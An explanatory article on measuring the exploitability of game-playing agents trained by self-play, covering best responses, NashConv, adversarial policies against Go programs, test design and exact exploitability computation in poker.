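# Exploitability and best-response testing of game strategies learned by self-play

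## Self-play, equilibrium and the meaning of exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a game-playing agent loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. It is used mainly for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, Go and heads-up (two-player) poker. It matters most for agents that learn by self-play, which means playing against current or past copies of themselves. Such agents have beaten the strongest human players at several of these games, but an opponent they have not faced, perhaps a poor player in general, might beat them again and again. Best-response testing searches for that opponent. The tester fixes the agent's policy, finds or trains an adversary against it, and records how much the adversary earns. Because the tester works from the agent's behaviour, the method applies even to a neural network whose weights nobody can interpret.

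### Games, information sets and policies

A game is zero-sum when whatever one player wins, the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives each player 0. Longer games can be represented as a tree. At each branching point, either a player chooses a move or chance determines what happens, as when cards are dealt. Each end point has a payoff.

Hidden cards complicate the tree because a player cannot always tell which point of it she has reached. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single round of betting, a player who holds the queen knows that her opponent has either the jack or the king. She cannot tell these two cases apart, so they form one information set, and she must play the same way in both. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) counts 12 information sets in Kuhn poker and about 3.19 × 10¹⁴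 in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the smallest poker game that people play competitively.

A policy, or strategy, gives the probability of each action at every information set. In Kuhn poker, for example, a policy might include the rule "with the queen, call a bet one time in three." In most games, the two seats differ because one player moves first or puts in a larger forced bet, so a complete agent needs a policy for each seat.

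### Best response, equilibrium and game value

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is to play paper every time, which earns 1 point a game. A best response may not be a good policy against other opponents, because always playing paper loses every game to someone who always plays scissors.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players pick each move with probability one third. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, explain that equilibria are especially important in two-player zero-sum games because a player who follows an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players alternate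 seats. In rock-paper-scissors that player cannot win on average either, but in poker she can, because opponents lose chips through their own mistakes even when she doesn't try to exploit them.

The guarantee fails with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes an equilibrium independently and takes her own position from it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other.

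Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game also gives each seat the same expected payoff, called the game's value for that seat. The value is zero for both seats in rock-paper-scissors, but many other games favour one side. Bowling and colleagues proved that heads-up limit hold'em has a positive value for the dealer. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) estimates the first mover's value at about 0.67 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players cannot see each other's marks, and at 1.0 in a 3×3 version of Dark Hex, where the first mover can force a win. Losing as second mover in this version of Dark Hex therefore doesn't show that a strategy is flawed, and a fair measure has to account for the seat.

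### Exploitability and NashConv

Write π₁ and π₂ for the agent's policies in seats 1 and 2, and v₁ and v₂ for the game values of those seats. Let b₂ be the best response to π₁, which an opponent plays from seat 2, and b₁ the best response to π₂, which an opponent plays from seat 1. With u₁ and u₂ for the expected earnings of each seat, the agent's shortfalls are

δ₁ = v₁ − u₁(π₁, b₂)

δ₂ = v₂ − u₂(b₁, π₂)

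Neither shortfall can be negative, since no policy earns more than the game value against its own best response. NashConv is their sum and exploitability their average:

NashConv = δ₁ + δ₂

Exploitability = (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

Both are zero exactly when the agent's two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

The formulas appear to require the game value, which is as hard to compute as an optimal policy. Adding the two seats removes it. The game is zero-sum, so v₁ + v₂ = 0, and whatever the agent loses the best response wins. What remains is

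NashConv = u₂(π₁, b₂) + u₁(b₁, π₂)

that is, the best responses' earnings from the two seats. (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the same derivation, but their last step lacks a minus sign.) Take an invented agent for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe that earns 0.50 as first mover and −0.80 as second mover against its best responses. Measured from the game value of 0.67, its shortfalls are 0.17 and 0.13, which sum to 0.30. Someone who had never heard of the game value would add the opponents' earnings, −0.50 and 0.80, and also arrive at 0.30. The exploitability is 0.15.

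With this shortcut, the total no longer shows which seat is weak, but one seat's shortfall can never exceed NashConv, which is twice the exploitability. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) states a similar bound for n players, where one player can gain up to n times the average by deviating, even when that average is low.

Two bookkeeping details cause trouble in practice. First, *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for game research, computes each player's incentive to deviate from the current pair of policies instead of the shortfall from the game value. The individual terms differ from δ₁ and δ₂, but their sum is the same because the two players' current payoffs cancel. Second, chess players usually count 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, so the two players' scores sum to 1 instead of 0, and the tester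 must subtract 1 from the sum of the best-response scores before dividing by two.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the whole calculation at once. Suppose an agent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

| Opponent plays | Beats the agent | Loses to the agent | Earns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 50% (rock) | 25% (scissors) | 0.25 |
| Rock | 25% (scissors) | 25% (paper) | 0 |
| Scissors | 25% (paper) | 50% (rock) | −0.25 |

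Paper is the best response. A mixture of moves scores a weighted average of the values in the last column, so no mixture does better. The seats are identical, so NashConv is 0.50 and exploitability is 0.25. An agent that always played rock would have the maximum exploitability of 1. The equilibrium opponent, which plays each move a third of the time, averages (0.25 + 0 − 0.25) / 3 = 0 against the flawed agent. Even a million games against this opponent would therefore not reveal the agent's flaw, but an opponent that always plays paper would expose it quickly.

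Poker researchers express exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/h or, in many papers, mb/g or mbb/g. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand, and the small blind is usually half of it. A player who folds every hand therefore loses 500 from one seat and 1,000 from the other, an average of 750 mbb/h. An agent with an exploitability of 750 or more would do no worse against its best response by folding every hand. For comparison, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cite a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/h.

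Timbers and colleagues list the same always-fold player at 1.50. They measure NashConv in big blinds, so half their figure matches the 750 mbb/h. Some papers, including *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), use "exploitability" for the undivided sum. Readers therefore need to check the formula before comparing numbers across papers, since an agent may appear half as exploitable only because the definition changed.

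### Why win rates and ratings cannot replace the measure

A match between two agents gives a rough lower bound on the loser's exploitability. If an agent loses 77 mbb/h to some opponent over many hands in alternating seats, a best response to it must win at least about that much. The result gives little indication of how much more a better-chosen opponent could win. Johanson and colleagues calculated exact exploitability for seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and compared it with their match results against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program.

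| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper finished ahead of Hyperborean.IRO although it was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO lost only 9 mbb/h to the leader and won that year's bankroll event, which rewards total winnings from the field, although a best response would have won 399 mbb/h against it. Its designers had accepted a weaker worst case in exchange for larger profits from weak opponents. Johanson and colleagues also caution that an adversary who didn't know the most robust program's complete strategy in advance would be unlikely to win even the 135 mbb/h that a best response could win against it.

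The gap between match results and exploitability can be much wider. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm called A2C to train an agent for Leduc poker, a small research game. The agent lost 0.72 a game to a near-equilibrium policy. Its NashConv was 4.78, which means a best response would win about 2.4 a game against it, more than three times the loss in the match. A player who chose actions at random had a NashConv of 4.74, so in the worst case the trained agent was no better than chance, which the match result did not show.

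Scores also depend on who else is in the pool. The rock-heavy agent from the worked example averages 0.25 a game against opponents who always play scissors, while the equilibrium player averages zero. In a tournament full of scissors players, the rock-heavy agent would therefore rank above the unexploitable equilibrium player.

Ratings have this problem too, and a second one. The Elo system, used in chess, gives every player one number and predicts the chance that A beats B from the difference in their ratings, as 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(A) − f(B)))), where f is the rating and α sets the scale. This formula cannot represent a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because A's rating would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. For rock, paper and scissors, the best fit gives all three the same rating and so predicts a 50% chance of winning in each pairing,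 although the winner of each is certain.

Games with such cycles are non-transitive. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites cyclic behaviour in the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counts rock-paper-scissors cycles in records of online chess, a game with no hidden information, and *JiangJun* (2023) reports non-transitivity among successive versions of a self-play agent for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In the Xiangqi data, cycles are most common at middling ratings and become rarer towards the top. This is mildly reassuring about strong players who have met each other, but it does not show whether cycles would appear with opponents outside the sample. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues observe in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle of which only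 part has been seen, just as rock looks worse than paper to someone who has never seen scissors.

Matches are still useful evidence. When Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms on five games, the head-to-head results followed much the same pattern as exact exploitability. Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones in games such as chess. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong program with one losing line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats either of them every time. Distinguishing the two requires considering how hard it is to find the opponent that wins.

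### Why self-play can go round in circles

Plain self-play repeatedly finds a policy that beats the current one and makes it the new current policy. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. The assumption holds in a transitive game, so the agent improves. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new version wins every game against the previous one, but exploitability stays at its maximum of 1.

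The problem remains when the policy changes in smaller steps. *GARIP* (2026) reports that in rock-paper-scissors, self-play by gradient ascent, which shifts the probabilities slightly towards whatever currently earns more, spirals outward from the equilibrium for as long as training continues. Rudolph and colleagues point out that some other algorithms cannot reach the equilibrium even in principle, because they always output a single preferred action and the equilibrium requires a random choice. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) describe a related problem in which agents that learn side by side overfit to one another's habits and play poorly with anyone else.

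Self-play does aim at equilibrium when the training procedure takes past policies into account. In fictitious play, the oldest such method, each player computes a best response to the average of all the opponent's earlier policies. Each new version shifts that average less as the history grows, so the swings between rock, paper and scissors shrink, and in two-player zero-sum games the exploitability of the average goes to zero. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the method behind most strong poker programs, has a similar guarantee, which also applies to the average policy over all iterations. The latest version may still be cycling. Another remedy is to sample training opponents from past versions.

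Regularisation acts directly on the latest policy. The trainer subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference, such as a uniformly random policy, and this pull towards the reference damps the spiral. If the penalty never fades, the policy settles at the equilibrium of the game as altered by the penalty, which is some distance from the equilibrium of the original game. According to Fan and Farina, theorists have shown that policy-gradient learning with suitable regularisation approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games in time polynomial in the number of states. Experiments also support regularisation. Across 7,000 training runs by Rudolph and colleagues, ordinary policy-gradient methods with well-tuned regularisation matched or beat algorithms built on fictitious play and CFR. However, four of the five games were similar, and the team warns against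 treating the result as general.

A theorem about a method also does not rule out mistakes in a particular program. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ran a version of fictitious play on Kuhn poker, and its exploitability stalled at 0.33. When computing best responses, the program had treated all the opponent's possible cards as equally likely, even though a bet or a pass changes the odds of each card. Measuring exploitability in Kuhn poker takes so little compute that such an error can be exposed. Fan and Farina could compute exact exploitability for their own agents in mid-sized games, but for no-limit Texas hold'em they had to use matches against Slumbot, an established poker program.

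## Setting the conditions of a test

Before the first game, a tester has to settle several conditions that each affect what the result means. She needs to know what she can obtain from the agent and make sure it doesn't change during the test. She also decides what the opponent may do, how to score the games and how much effort to put into the attack.

### Access to the agent

Some methods only require playing against the agent, while others require looking up how it would act in situations that never arise in play. The table is ordered by the access required, from least to most.

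| Access | What the tester obtains | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Game outcomes | Moves and results of games against the agent | Matches; opponents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Action probabilities | The agent's probability for each action at any information set the tester chooses | Exact best response; local best response, a search-based test for poker |
| Network outputs during search | The agent's predicted move in every position that the opponent's search considers | Opponents that combine learning with search |
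| Weights | The network's parameters | Attacks that follow gradients through the network or start from a copy of it |

Ordinary reinforcement learning can train an opponent against a fixed agent from game outcomes alone, because the agent is part of the opponent's environment. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles, trains an opponent this way and reports the opponent's highest win rate. The opponent has to discover every weakness by trial and error, so it may need a great many games.

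An exact calculation needs the agent's action probabilities at every information set. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes how to collect them from a network that relies on a memory of the game so far. The evaluation program visits each information set, replays the observations and actions that lead to it, and reads off the probabilities of the legal actions. It uses the real game, not the model of the game that the agent learned during training. *NashPG* (2025) also tabulates action probabilities for Kuhn and Leduc poker. For larger games, it trains a new opponent against the fixed policy, which requires only game outcomes.

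Local best response also needs probabilities, though not at every information set. After each of the agent's actions, the tester asks how likely that action was with each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands, and uses the answers to infer which hands the agent probably holds. Before each of her own actions, she asks how often the agent would fold each hand to every bet size she is considering, including bets she decides not to make. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, estimate that considering n bet sizes takes up to 1,326n + 1 times as much computation as playing an ordinary hand. The factor falls to about n + 1 if most of the program's computation goes into a calculation that covers all hands at once. Access also depended on the cooperation of developers. Lisý and Bowling approached those of the top three programs in the 2016 Annual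 Computer Poker Competition, and two were able to supply a program and build the interface in time.

An opponent that plans ahead has to predict the agent's replies. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. When their adversary's search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's own network to choose the reply. KataGo also searches before it moves. Against a version that searched only a little, one adversary won 15% of games when it ignored KataGo's search and 88% when it simulated that search. Full simulation multiplies the adversary's compute by the size of KataGo's search.

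None of these methods needs the agent's weights, so all are black-box tests in the sense that they rely on what the agent does. But the tester may still have unlimited queries to a private copy, which Wang and colleagues call gray-box access. They treat an attack on a program the adversary has never met as an extreme black-box case. Their main adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo, but only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never met. Limiting queries gives little protection once a person understands the weakness. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat Leela Zero.

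### A frozen agent

Exploitability is defined for a fixed policy. If the agent learns during the test, the result does not measure the exploitability of either its initial or its final policy.

A program can mislead a tester even if it remembers only its own earlier choices. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a variant of matching pennies. The first player secretly chooses heads or tails. Chance then publicly selects situation s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and the second player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The second player cannot be exploited as long as the probabilities of choosing heads at s₁ and s₂ average one half.

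PlayCache, a program playing in the second seat, plays heads in whichever situation comes up first and tails in the other, then repeats those choices in later games. A tester who queries it at s₁ and then s₂ records heads at s₁ and tails at s₂. Querying in the opposite order swaps the two answers. Either set of answers, treated as a fixed strategy, has an exploitability of zero. Yet PlayCache always plays heads in its first real game, so an opponent who knows this wins that game. The opponent has no advantage afterwards, so the average loss over k games is 1/k. Šustr and colleagues propose measuring such programs over a whole series of games, but the calculation grows exponentially with the length of the series.

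Programs that search during play can be exploitable even when each search finds a near-equilibrium policy for the whole game. The program uses only the part of each policy that covers its current situation, and parts of different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. In the pennies game, one equilibrium policy plays heads at s₁ and tails at s₂, and another tosses a coin in both. A program that always plays heads at s₁ and tosses a coin at s₂ plays heads 75% of the time, so an opponent who always chooses heads wins 0.5 per game on average. Šustr and colleagues imitated a published search method, Online Outcome Sampling, in this game. The policies from individual searches had an exploitability of about 0.001, but the policy assembled from them had an exploitability of 0.17. They chose starting values that made the searches likely to reach different equilibria, so the experiment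 shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how large it usually is.

Querying every information set gives a valid answer when the agent's probabilities do not depend on earlier games or queries. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), exploitability is particularly easy to compute for programs that always follow one equilibrium, even if they compute it piece by piece. Šustr and colleagues include the poker programs DeepStack and Libratus in this group. Libratus also changed overnight during its match against professionals, however, so a test of it would have to specify the day. Querying the same information sets in different orders would reveal programs like PlayCache, whose probabilities depend on earlier queries.

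Time limits are a more ordinary source of variation. A program that searches for a fixed time gets further on a faster computer, so its policy changes with the hardware. Timbers and colleagues gave both players 100 milliseconds a move on the same machine when they tested their version of AlphaZero, a self-play program for board games. Wang and colleagues instead fixed the number of visits, the steps by which KataGo's search explores possible continuations. The search budget can decide the result, so for testing purposes the same program with two very different budgets is two different agents. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary against a version of KataGo that they had hardened against earlier attacks. The adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits a move and 4% when KataGo used 4,096.

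Many agents choose their actions at random, and some return only the chosen action, not the probabilities. A tester can estimate the probabilities by asking for an action many times in the same situation. Lisý and Bowling add that the action the agent then plays must be a new, independent sample. Suppose a tester asks a perfect rock-paper-scissors player for a sample and gets rock. If the agent then plays that same rock, the tester can win with paper, and she could win every game this way even though the policy is unexploitable. If the agent draws again, the first sample doesn't help her and she breaks even on average.

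With fresh samples, the opponent never has more information than a legal opponent could have, so its winnings remain a lower bound on exploitability. Using too few samples weakens the opponent but does not invalidate the bound. Lisý and Bowling used 10 samples per estimate against a poker program that randomly rounded bets outside its set of sizes to sizes in the set, and their opponent still won 1,981 ± 224 mbb/h. The margin of error is wide because the program's slow responses limited the number of hands.

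### The opponent's powers

A best response has to obey the rules of the game. The adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained could only place stones or pass, like any other player. They contrast this with another group's attack from about the same time, which added two moves to the board before KataGo's turn. The added moves made it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move, and an attacker who can impose moves could simply make KataGo resign.

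In games with hidden information, the tester has to decide what the opponent can see. The opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained knows the agent's policy, so it can calculate how likely each hidden hand is from the agent's earlier actions. It does not see the cards themselves, because a player who saw them could win more than any legal opponent. With more than two players, the tester also has to decide how many seats the opponent controls. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, with one trained opponent against two copies of Solly. Two opponents working together might win more, but that would test resistance to collusion.

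Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studies an attacker that deletes some of the agent's legal actions without warning before the agent chooses, which no player can do. In an enlarged version of Leduc poker, the agent lost 3.00 a hand when the attacker had learned which actions to delete, 0.63 when the deletions were random and 0.09 when there were none.

These losses don't measure exploitability, because deleting actions creates a different game, in which even a perfect policy for the original game can lose. For example, if an attacker takes paper away from an equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors, the player is left with rock and scissors in equal proportion. An opponent who always plays rock then wins half the games and ties the rest.

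Most of Kujur's agents also kept learning during the attack. In standard Leduc poker, one agent averaged +0.05 a hand with all its actions available. It lost 0.58 a hand when the deletions applied only during evaluation and 2.65 when it continued training under them, so much of the damage arose during learning. In a resource-collection game, always deleting one move raised the affected player's result by 0.32. Losing options cannot raise a player's game value in a zero-sum game, so the gain must have come from what the agents learned or from chance. Kujur calls the experiments tests of structural robustness. They are relevant where actions can disappear, such as when a robot's motor fails, but the results do not belong in a table of exploitabilities.

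### Payoffs and the effort behind an exploit

In some games exploitability hardly distinguishes one agent from another. One example is a game with no chance, no hidden information and no draws, in which a win counts 1 and a loss −1. The player in one seat can force a win, so the game value is 1 for that seat and −1 for the other. If the agent always makes the same move in the same position, a best response beats it either every time or never. The agent therefore falls short of the game value by 0 or 2 in the winning seat, and by 0 in the losing seat, where the value is already −1. Averaged over the two seats, its exploitability can only be 0 or 1, so a strong program with one losing line can score the same as one that always resigns.

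Timbers and colleagues suggest telling such agents apart by how much training the opponent requires. Tseng and colleagues use a similar idea to define an agent's training-compute robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the agent in a stated share of games while using no more computation per move than the agent. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on this amount, because nobody can try every training method and another might need less computation.

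The measure depends on the share of games the adversary must win. At 50%, the computation required cannot exceed that used to train the agent itself, because an agent wins half its games against its own copy. An attacker who has the weights gets that copy without any training, so the measure falls to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore report win rates together with computation, and they check that the adversary is not just a better Go player. Their main adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

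The compute reported for an attack also depends on how it is counted. That adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which Wang and colleagues estimated was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate for KataGo and put the share at 10%. One of their later adversaries, built on earlier ones, took 3,671 GPU-days in total, or about 9% of the compute used to train the KataGo version it attacked. Only 293 of those GPU-days were new, which is 0.7%. The total is the better guide to how hard it was to develop the attack from scratch, while the smaller figure shows how little compute someone who already has the earlier adversary needs to adapt it.

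### Budget, repeats and stopping rule

A trained opponent may fail because the agent is robust or because the training went badly, and a single run is not enough to tell which. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which concerns policies for large groups of agents, sets an attack budget of three opponents with different methods and starting points, each allowed 50,000 training episodes. It reports the best result as a lower bound on exploitability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains exploiters to convergence with three random seeds and also includes attempts by human players to exploit the agent.

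Convergence alone is a weak stopping rule, because training can level off before the opponent has found an exploit. In their repeated attacks on KataGo, Tseng and colleagues stopped when the adversary won most games at a chosen search budget or reached a computation limit. Testers should set such a rule before the test. Otherwise, they can stop early if they hope the agent is robust, or continue until they get a lucky result if they hope to find an exploit.

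Picking the best of several opponents by their test results overstates its win rate, even if the test is otherwise sound. If ten opponents each play 1,000 games with a 50% chance of winning each game, the best will on average win about 52.4%. Measuring the chosen opponent's win rate on new games removes this bias. Random exploratory moves, which help an opponent learn, should be turned off during these games, as they are in *Beyond Reasoning*.

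Playing more games gives a more precise estimate of the win rate. Wang and colleagues' adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 94% to 97%. At ten million visits, a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer. The team played 50 games at that setting, and the adversary won 72% of them, with an interval of roughly 58% to 84%.

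### What a test report must state

- The version of the agent, its search budget per move, and whether anything carries over from one game to the next.
- The level of access, and any limit on queries.
- The rules, including the scoring rules in Go and the permitted bet sizes in poker, and the seats that the opponent controls.
- The payoff scale and the formula, particularly whether the figure is NashConv or exploitability.
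- The attack methods, the starting point of each opponent, the number of runs and any tuning.
- The computation spent, including the cost of any earlier adversary, and the stopping rule.
- The number of evaluation games, the confidence interval, and whether the tester also used those games to choose the opponent.
- Whether the result is exact or a lower bound.

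## Computing exploitability exactly

A tester who knows the agent's action probabilities at every information set can calculate a best response by going through the game tree once for each seat. This gives the agent's exact exploitability, so she doesn't need to estimate it by playing games against the agent.

### The recursive calculation

The program follows every line of play from the start of the game to its end, then works back to the start.

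1. On the way down, it keeps a reach probability for every state. This is the product of the probabilities of all the chance events and agent's actions that lead there. The tester's own actions don't count, because the program has yet to choose them.
2. At an end point, it multiplies the tester's payoff in each state by that state's reach probability, then adds up the results over all the states she cannot tell apart.
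3. Where chance or the agent acts, it adds up the values of the branches. It doesn't weight them, because the reach probabilities already include the weights.
4. Where the tester acts, it compares the values of her actions at that information set and keeps the highest. The action with that value becomes part of the best response.

The value computed for the start of the game is what a best response earns per game from that seat. Johanson and colleagues call this the conventional method. The method can ignore mixtures of the tester's actions, as in rock-paper-scissors.

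Kuhn poker is small enough that exploitability can be computed by hand. Each player antes 1 and receives one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. The first player checks or bets 1. If the first player checks, the second player can check or bet 1. A player facing a bet calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains 2 if a bet was called and 1 otherwise.

At equilibrium, the second player always bets or calls with the king. With the queen, he checks when he can and calls a bet one time in three. With the jack, he folds to a bet, but after a check he bluffs one time in three. The first player then loses an average of 1/18 per hand. Suppose the agent under test follows this policy in the second seat, except that it always calls a bet with the queen.

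Consider a tester who holds the queen and checks. The agent has either the king or the jack, and each of these deals has a probability of 1/6, or 3/18. It always bets the king, so the reach probability of a bet from the king is 3/18. It bets the jack one time in three, which gives 1/18. If the tester calls, she loses 2 to the king and wins 2 from the jack:

−2 × 3/18 + 2 × 1/18 = −4/18

If the tester folds, she loses 1 in both cases, which also comes to −4/18, so folding and calling tie. The case where the agent holds the jack and checks behind has a reach probability of 2/18, and the tester wins 1 there. Checking with the queen is therefore worth −4/18 + 2/18 = −2/18.

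A program that ignored the reach probabilities would treat the king and the jack as equally likely after the bet, so calling would appear to break even. The faulty Kuhn poker program described earlier made this kind of mistake.

The same steps give a value for each of the tester's cards and first actions. For comparison, the table also includes values against an agent without the flaw.

| Tester's card and first action | Against the equilibrium policy | Against the agent under test |
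|---|---|---|
| King, bet | 7/18 | 9/18 |
| King, check | 7/18 | 7/18 |
| Queen, bet | −3/18 | −3/18 |
| Queen, check | −2/18 | −2/18 |
| Jack, bet | −6/18 | −12/18 |
| Jack, check | −6/18 | −6/18 |

The best response bets with the king and checks with the other two cards. It earns 9/18 − 2/18 − 6/18 = 1/18 a hand, whereas the first player's game value is −1/18. The agent's shortfall in this seat is the difference, 1/9. If the agent plays perfectly in the other seat, its exploitability is half of that, or 1/18.

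The program has to choose one action for the whole information set. If it chose separately for each deal, the tester would in effect see the agent's card, and the program would calculate her earnings as 5/18, five times the correct figure.

An opponent who plays an equilibrium policy never benefits from the flaw. Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibrium policies for the first player, who bets the jack with some probability α, at most one third, and the king with probability 3α. Against this agent, a bet with the jack is worth 6/18 less than a check, and a bet with the king is worth 2/18 more. She therefore loses 6α/18 by bluffing with the jack and gains 3α × 2/18 = 6α/18 by betting the king. These cancel, so she still loses 1/18 a hand, as she would against a perfect opponent.

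### From ten years to 76 CPU-days

Texas hold'em gives each player two private cards and adds five public cards in stages, with four rounds of betting. Johanson and colleagues calculated that the two-player limit version has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. A program that examined three billion states a second would need about ten years to visit each one once. In 2011 the team reduced the work with four changes that kept the result exact.

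The largest saving came from following the public tree, which contains only the bets and the public cards. The agent doesn't know the tester's hand, so the probability that it has reached a given point with a given hand is the same whatever the tester holds. The conventional method looks up the agent's policy again for each of the tester's hands, while the new program looks it up once for all of them. It passes a list of reach probabilities down the tree, one for each of the agent's hands, and brings back a list of values, one for each of the tester's hands. The team estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

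The next change speeds up the comparison of hands at the end of play. With five public cards on the table, each player could hold any of 1,081 hands, so comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. The program instead sorts the hands by strength and moves up the list, keeping running totals of the probability that the agent holds a weaker, equal or stronger hand. Two players can't hold the same card, so the program subtracts the agent's hands that contain either of the tester's cards. This subtracts the hand containing both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. The whole procedure is 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair.

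The program also uses the symmetry between suits. Before any public cards appear, a hand of two hearts is worth the same as a hand of two spades with the same ranks. The program evaluates one hand from each group of equivalent hands and multiplies by the size of the group, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This works only if the agent plays all the hands in a group identically, so it doesn't work for a neural network that has learned to treat suits slightly differently.

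Finally, the tree divides into 24,570 parts after the first three public cards, and the program can solve each part separately. One part takes about 4.5 minutes, so the whole calculation takes 76 CPU-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

Johanson and colleagues checked the program on simple strategies. For a player who always raises, they computed an exploitability of 3,698 mbb/h, which matched a figure that a poker forum member had calculated independently in 2007. A player who always calls has an exploitability of 1,163 mbb/h, and loses more to a best response than a player who always folds.

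### Strategies that overfit their abstraction

Johanson and colleagues used ten CPU-years to compute the exploitability of more than three dozen strategies, including the 2010 competition programs compared earlier. Limit hold'em was too large for the solvers of the time, so the programs' developers grouped similar hands into "buckets" to make a smaller game, called an abstraction. They solved this game with CFR and played the result in the real one. They expected larger abstractions to give less exploitable strategies, but earlier work on a toy poker game had found cases where a finer abstraction gave a much more exploitable strategy. In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that exploitability fell as the abstraction grew, for all four types of abstraction they tested.

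A comparison of the University of Alberta's own programs from 2007 to 2010 also showed a steady fall in exploitability, but it left out the 2009 competition entry. Bowling and colleagues later listed that program at 441 mbb/h, compared with 267 for its 2008 predecessor. The 2009 program's developers had solved a much finer abstraction in separate fragments, which gives no guarantee about exploitability.

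Solving one abstraction more precisely could also make a strategy more exploitable in the real game. As CFR ran, exploitability kept falling in the abstract game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Johanson and colleagues call this a form of overfitting. The abstract game groups the opponent's hands into buckets too, so the strategy is never trained against an opponent who can distinguish between hands in the same bucket.

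Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) measured the effect in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* and proposed a remedy called CFR-BR. The agent still uses buckets, but it trains against an opponent who sees every card distinction and plays a best response. Because computing a full best response in every round of training would take far too long, CFR-BR samples some public cards and computes a best response only for the play that follows them. Ordinary CFR controls the opponent's earlier decisions. Given enough time, CFR-BR finds the least exploitable strategy that the buckets can represent.

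| Abstraction, each with 57 million information sets | CFR at its lowest (mbb/h) | CFR at the end (mbb/h) | CFR-BR (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets, remembers earlier buckets | 277 | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets, forgets some earlier information | 241 | 289 | 61 |

Most of the CFR strategies' exploitability therefore came from how they were trained, since much less exploitable strategies were possible with the same buckets. In the far larger abstraction behind Alberta's 2011 competition program, CFR-BR reduced exploitability from 104 to 41 mbb/h. Even strategies small enough to fit on a floppy disk were exploitable for only 218 and 176 mbb/h, less than most of the 2010 competitors were.

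However, the safer strategies lost to the CFR strategies from the same abstractions by between 17 and 26 mbb/h. A developer who chose between the two by playing them against each other would have picked the CFR strategy, which was about three to five times as exploitable.

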